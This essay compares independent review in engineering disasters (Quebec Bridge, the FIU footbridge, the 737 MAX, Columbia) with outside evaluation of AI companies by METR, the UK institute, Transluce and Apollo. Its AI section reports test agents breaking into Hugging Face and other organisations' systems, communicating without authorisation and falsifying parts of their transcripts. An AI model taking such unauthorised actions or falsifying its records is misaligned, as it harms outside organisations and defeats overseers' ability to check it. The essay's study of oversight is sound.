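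A smaller experiment, by Raymond Panko in 1999, comes closer to reviewing. He gave 60 students a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors on average, and groups of three found 83%. If the three members of a group had each missed 37% independently, together they would have missed only about 5% (0.37³), but the groups missed 17%.

Cooper's check of the Quebec Bridge's weight is an extreme case. He started from Szlapka's figures, so he would have missed nearly all the errors in them, however carefully he worked.

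### The Florida bridge: a review that left out the fatal joint

On 15 March 2018 an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University, in the Miami area, collapsed onto a busy road and killed six people. Its main span had been in place for five days. An independent engineer had reviewed the design, as the state required.

FIGG Bridge Engineers, which designed the bridge, had itself hired the firm that reviewed the design, Louis Berger. Louis Berger first proposed a fee of $110,000 and ten weeks of work, but the two firms settled on $61,000 and seven weeks, with a narrower scope. Its reviewer modelled the finished bridge on a computer but did not check the stages of construction or the joints where the truss members met the deck. The span failed at one of those joints during construction.

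The NTSB, the federal board that later investigated the Titan, concluded in 2019 that FIGG had underestimated the load on the joint and overestimated its strength. It named the inadequate review as a contributing cause, and found that Louis Berger lacked the state's qualification for this type of work. FIGG disputed the conclusion about the joint and blamed the builders for not roughening a concrete surface so that the next layer would grip it. The NTSB replied that the joint would have been too weak even with a properly roughened surface.

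A more skilled reviewer working to the same narrow scope could easily have missed the error too. The fuller review would have cost $49,000 more. At $10 million per life, the value used in the Titan calculation, that was worth paying if it reduced the chance of a collapse that killed six people by at least one in 1,200.

Large cracks near the joint gave a second chance to prevent the collapse. They grew after the span went into place, but FIGG's engineers decided that they were not a safety problem and planned to tighten the steel rods inside the cracked member. Nobody outside the firm reviewed that plan, and the road stayed open. The span fell while workers were tightening the rods. The NTSB criticised FIGG, the builder, the university, the state and the firm inspecting the work for not stopping when they saw the cracks. Like the bent chords at Quebec, the cracks were evidence that no design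 review had considered, so the design needed another review.

### The 737 MAX: employees who checked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft as safe.

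The FAA delegates most of the checks on a new airliner to the manufacturer's own employees, as the law allows. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen.

These employees had the knowledge and access that Louis Berger's reviewer lacked, but they were not independent. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report, 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal Boeing survey said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

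The FAA's own engineers also reviewed an out-of-date design. MCAS could originally move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the system would work at low speeds, and key FAA staff did not learn about the change. An engineer who knew only about the weaker version might have thought it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

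Delegation has a respectable defence. The manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need far more specialists to replace them. Air travel also became very safe while regulators relied on delegation. A committee appointed by the transport secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process with the MAX and that delegation was an effective part of it. This supports keeping delegation for routine checks, but it is a weaker case for delegating the review of a new system that can take control from the pilots, on an aircraft the company is hurrying to sell.

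The FAA found another hazard when it examined the aircraft more closely after the crashes. In June 2019 its pilots were testing Boeing's repaired software in a simulator when they discovered that a fault in a flight computer could push the nose down. Boeing redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. The FAA had examined this aircraft before, but this time it did the tests itself, with the fleet grounded and under worldwide public scrutiny. At the end of 2020 Congress changed the law to give the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and to forbid managers from interfering with them.

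### Columbia and NASA's independent engineers

NASA had a safety organisation when it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but that organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money. The board that investigated the accident thought this made the safety organisation too weak to challenge the programme. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to launch could then no longer waive a requirement about foam.

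NASA opened the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The center has its own budget and lends experts to examine difficult problems in any programme. NASA later set up a separate technical authority under its chief engineer, but soon reorganised it to work partly through the managers of the agency's field centres. This kept the engineers close to the hardware but also brought them closer to the people running the projects.

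The new system faced a public test before the shuttle Discovery's flight in July 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching, because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the heat shield, the crew could take refuge on the space station and wait for rescue. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because they agreed that the risk was mainly to the vehicle. Discovery landed safely.

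As with Artemis II, the landing is weak evidence of who was right. But the decision-maker heard the full objection from people whose budgets did not depend on the launch, and had to give a reason that others could examine. None of this happened with Challenger. This process did not make NASA's reviews permanently reliable, as Starliner later showed.

### The case against review

Review costs money and time. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the failure would cost $100 million, and a reviewer would find the flaw 60% of the time. The review is then worth

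1% × 60% × $100 million = $600,000

on average. A second reviewer who errs independently catches another 24% of flaws, which is worth $240,000. One with similar blind spots catches only another 12%, worth $120,000. If each review costs $150,000, including the delay, the first is an excellent investment and the second pays only if the reviewers are really different. For a garden shed, even the first would be a waste.

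Delaying a new design can lead to deaths if the design would replace something more dangerous. Reviewers also raise false alarms, which take time to answer.

Cooper's complaint about responsibility also deserves an answer, because when several people sign a drawing, each may assume that the others have checked it. At Quebec, Schreiber's department relied on Cooper, who relied on Szlapka's weights. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 40% of errors. If two reviewers relax and each miss 55%, about 30% of errors get past both (assuming independence), which is still better than one careful reviewer. Two reviewers do worse than one only if each misses more than about 63%. That is a large lapse, but someone hurriedly signing another person's work could easily miss that much. Naming one engineer who remains responsible for the design, and having the reviewer sign only for a stated list of checks, would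 make it harder for either to shift responsibility to the other.

The most serious objection to expert review is that experts may reject a good design because it is unfamiliar. In 1867 James Eads, who had never built a bridge, planned to cross the Mississippi at St Louis with steel arches longer than any built before. Jacob Linville, a leading bridge engineer and a consultant to the project, refused to endorse the plan and called it "entirely unsafe and impracticable". Eads got rid of him and built the bridge, with a young Theodore Cooper as an inspector. It opened in 1874 and still carries traffic.

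Stockton Rush gave much the same reason for refusing certification of the Titan. Eads and Rush both dismissed expert critics, and Eads was right, so an expert's discomfort with a new design isn't enough to show that it's unsafe. The Titan's critics, though, could point to a specific weakness and a way to test for it. Innovators have a fair complaint when a reviewer's only objection is that nobody has done it before, or when published rules cover only the old materials. But a new design has more undiscovered ways to fail, so it needs a reviewer willing to work from tests instead of precedent.

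### What a useful review needs

These cases, most of them disasters, support five conditions.

| Condition | Where it was missing | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The Florida reviewer's firm lacked the required qualification | Has the reviewer worked on this kind of structure or system? |
| Full access | FAA staff did not know that MCAS had become stronger | Who must tell the reviewer about changes, and how soon? |
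| Pay and career outside the project | Boeing employed the people who checked for the FAA | Who chooses the reviewer, and who could dismiss them? |
| Time | Cooper was too busy with details to question the basic figures | Can the reviewer redo the most important calculations from scratch? |
| Power to stop or to publish | Quebec's inspectors could only ask Cooper and the managers for a decision | What happens if the reviewer says no? |

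Competence and independence can conflict, because the people most competent to judge a new system have often helped to build it or hope to work for the company that did. An organisation can ease this conflict by pairing an insider, who knows where the difficulties are, with an outsider from another field. It is easier to keep payment from influencing the review. The developer can pay through a regulator or an insurer that chooses the reviewer, so that a strict reviewer doesn't lose the next contract.

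The power to stop a project is the strongest safeguard, but also the most dangerous when the reviewer is timid or biased, because such a reviewer loses little by saying no. If Linville had held a veto, he might have prevented a good bridge. For many decisions, the power to publish is a reasonable alternative. The decision-maker can still go ahead, as Griffin did, but has to answer the objection in front of people who can judge the answer. This works only if those people can read the review, and the one for Artemis II was heavily redacted. Publishing is also too slow for an emergency. When a steel chord is bending further each day, someone at the site needs the authority to send the workers home before the experts have agreed on the cause.

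## Outside review of AI companies

Outside review of companies that build frontier models is mostly voluntary, and each company negotiates its own terms. The best-known reviewer is METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Donors fund METR, which takes no fee from the companies for its assessments, but the companies do give it free use of their models.

How much METR can see and publish depends on its agreement with the company. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could give the model tasks and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR has still published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated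 AI research, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined four companies as a whole to assess whether AI agents inside them could have begun running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded that Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of a model to test. The UK institute can also publish unfavourable findings. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the episode.

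Almost no one yet audits AI safety the way accountants audit company finances. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy, has founded a nonprofit institute to promote such audits. He told Fortune (2026) that business customers and insurers could insist on them. This would make auditors more independent, because they would have to satisfy someone other than the developer.

None of these reviewers can stop a release. The company decides, unless a government uses its legal powers to intervene.

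### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

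The investigators could answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The question was sensible, although a company might hope to find an excuse in the answer. The investigators thought the design had contributed.

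The agreement did not allow the investigators to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice when they needed more data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the agents' messages, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask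 for each dataset.

Six days was very little time to review 1,300 transcripts. Many of them ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read about three million tokens, which might be a single transcript.

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. The analysis agents made errors that took some time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not notice them lying, but could not rule it out. The investigators thought their data covered a bit over 90% of the relevant activity, and found that agents had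 falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The published report marks one redaction, about how the unreleased model was trained and used, and its authors say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The authors also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. It is hard to know how much those changes mattered, but the report's long, frank list of limitations suggests that OpenAI did not force the authors to sound more certain than they were.

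OpenAI published its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page outside assessment, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication or checked its claims, so their involvement does not mean they endorsed it.

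As Casar (2026) pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in its report that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication between agents as early as late May, but that nobody escalated its significance. This failure to escalate may be the most important fact about how OpenAI manages risk, but the outside investigators' narrow scope gave them no mandate to ask why it happened. Similarly, the contract for the reviewer of the Florida footbridge left out the stages of construction, and the bridge fell during one of them.

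Nolan reports that OpenAI faced criticism for giving METR so little time and access. Tomek Korbak, who says he was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, was among the researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Wijk and colleagues were more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent. It was better than no outside investigation, and OpenAI handed over more data when the first batch proved inadequate. But METR's standard for a thorough investigation is much higher. According to The Decoder, it includes searching the training data for similar incidents and running experiments that remove parts of that data to see which caused the behaviour.

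### Anthropic's missing logs

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. On 10 August, Texas congressman Casar and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic, asking it to publish the logs and answer 17 questions (Casar, 2026). Casar later questioned OpenAI about its dismissals.

Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. It said the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this assurance without the logs. He added that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year.

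Casar was right about the assurance. It is a claim about what would have happened with the safeguards on. The natural test is to rerun the same tasks with them on, which an outsider cannot do without knowing what the models did. But publishing complete logs could expose the victims' weaknesses and show others how to attack them. A reasonable compromise is to let a competent outsider read everything in confidence and publish a conclusion. Anthropic said on 31 August that it was planning an independent review with METR. Casar wanted Anthropic to promise to publish METR's findings in full, and to give a date.

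### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay on slowing down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever other companies did. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

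Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

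METR's first large assessment at Anthropic started on 12 August and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

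Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Outsiders must therefore still largely take the estimate on the word of the evaluators, who have less at stake than Anthropic.

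The access was still useful, because METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company privately put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty in the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

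### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff would have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get anything more, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

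Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was one of these. If Transluce found the next such model behaving dangerously, these terms would prevent it from telling the public.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people working inside OpenAI for four months will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo says in a statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.

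Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. It will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The rules on talking to staff matter most for safety objections. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The limit on publication is reasonable because it keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The requirement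 to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because an engineer who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to raise a concern through a channel that alerts them.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots are valuable but fall well short of Altman's promise and, judging by the published terms, he is right.

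### Why companies limit access

The companies have serious reasons for some of these limits. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said its redactions from METR's November report removed material that could speed up other developers. This is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race between AI companies, because publishing one company's methods in a review could make the race faster.

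Another worry is that someone could exploit a published weakness before the company repairs it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often follow a similar custom, but without a deadline, a company can delay publication indefinitely.

Outside testers can also create hazards. Anthropic's three break-ins began in an evaluation partner's test environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Afterwards Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and asked testers to adopt stricter precautions. That was prudent, but it also showed that the company can suspend an outside check whenever it chooses.

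A company could give the same reasons for redacting an embarrassing finding, and readers could not tell the difference. METR can at least disclose when redactions affect its conclusions. It would be better still if someone outside the company, such as a government institute with staff who hold security clearances, ruled on disputed redactions.

### The engineering conditions

The three arrangements with the clearest published terms only partly meet the conditions that emerged from the bridge, aircraft and shuttle cases.

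| Condition | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Met | Met | Met |
| Full access | Not met: OpenAI's own conduct was out of scope | Largely met: private report, internal data and interviews | Not met: selected models and tests |
| Independent pay and careers | Partly: no fee, but OpenAI granted the access | Partly: no fee, but Anthropic grants the access | Partly: no fee, but OpenAI approves the staff |
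| Time | Not met: six days | Probably met: eleven weeks | Unclear: six weeks |
| Power to publish | Mostly met | Partly: conclusions, but not most of the key evidence | Partly: nothing on internal-only models |
| Power to stop | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Competence comes with a reservation. METR reviews both companies, so any blind spot it has will probably affect its work at both.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic at all. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties, he says, would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges gives too little weight to METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, which show that it is willing to disagree in public. But he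 is right that METR's authority depends on Anthropic's permission. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn away its supervisors, an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, and this gives the evaluator a reason to be gentle.

Outside reviewers' inability to stop a company is less of a problem for releases than for tests. Before a release, a published objection may work nearly as well as a veto if the company has to answer it. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, when there was no release to delay. If Transluce's staff saw agents attacking another company, they could tell OpenAI, but their published terms give them no power to end the test.
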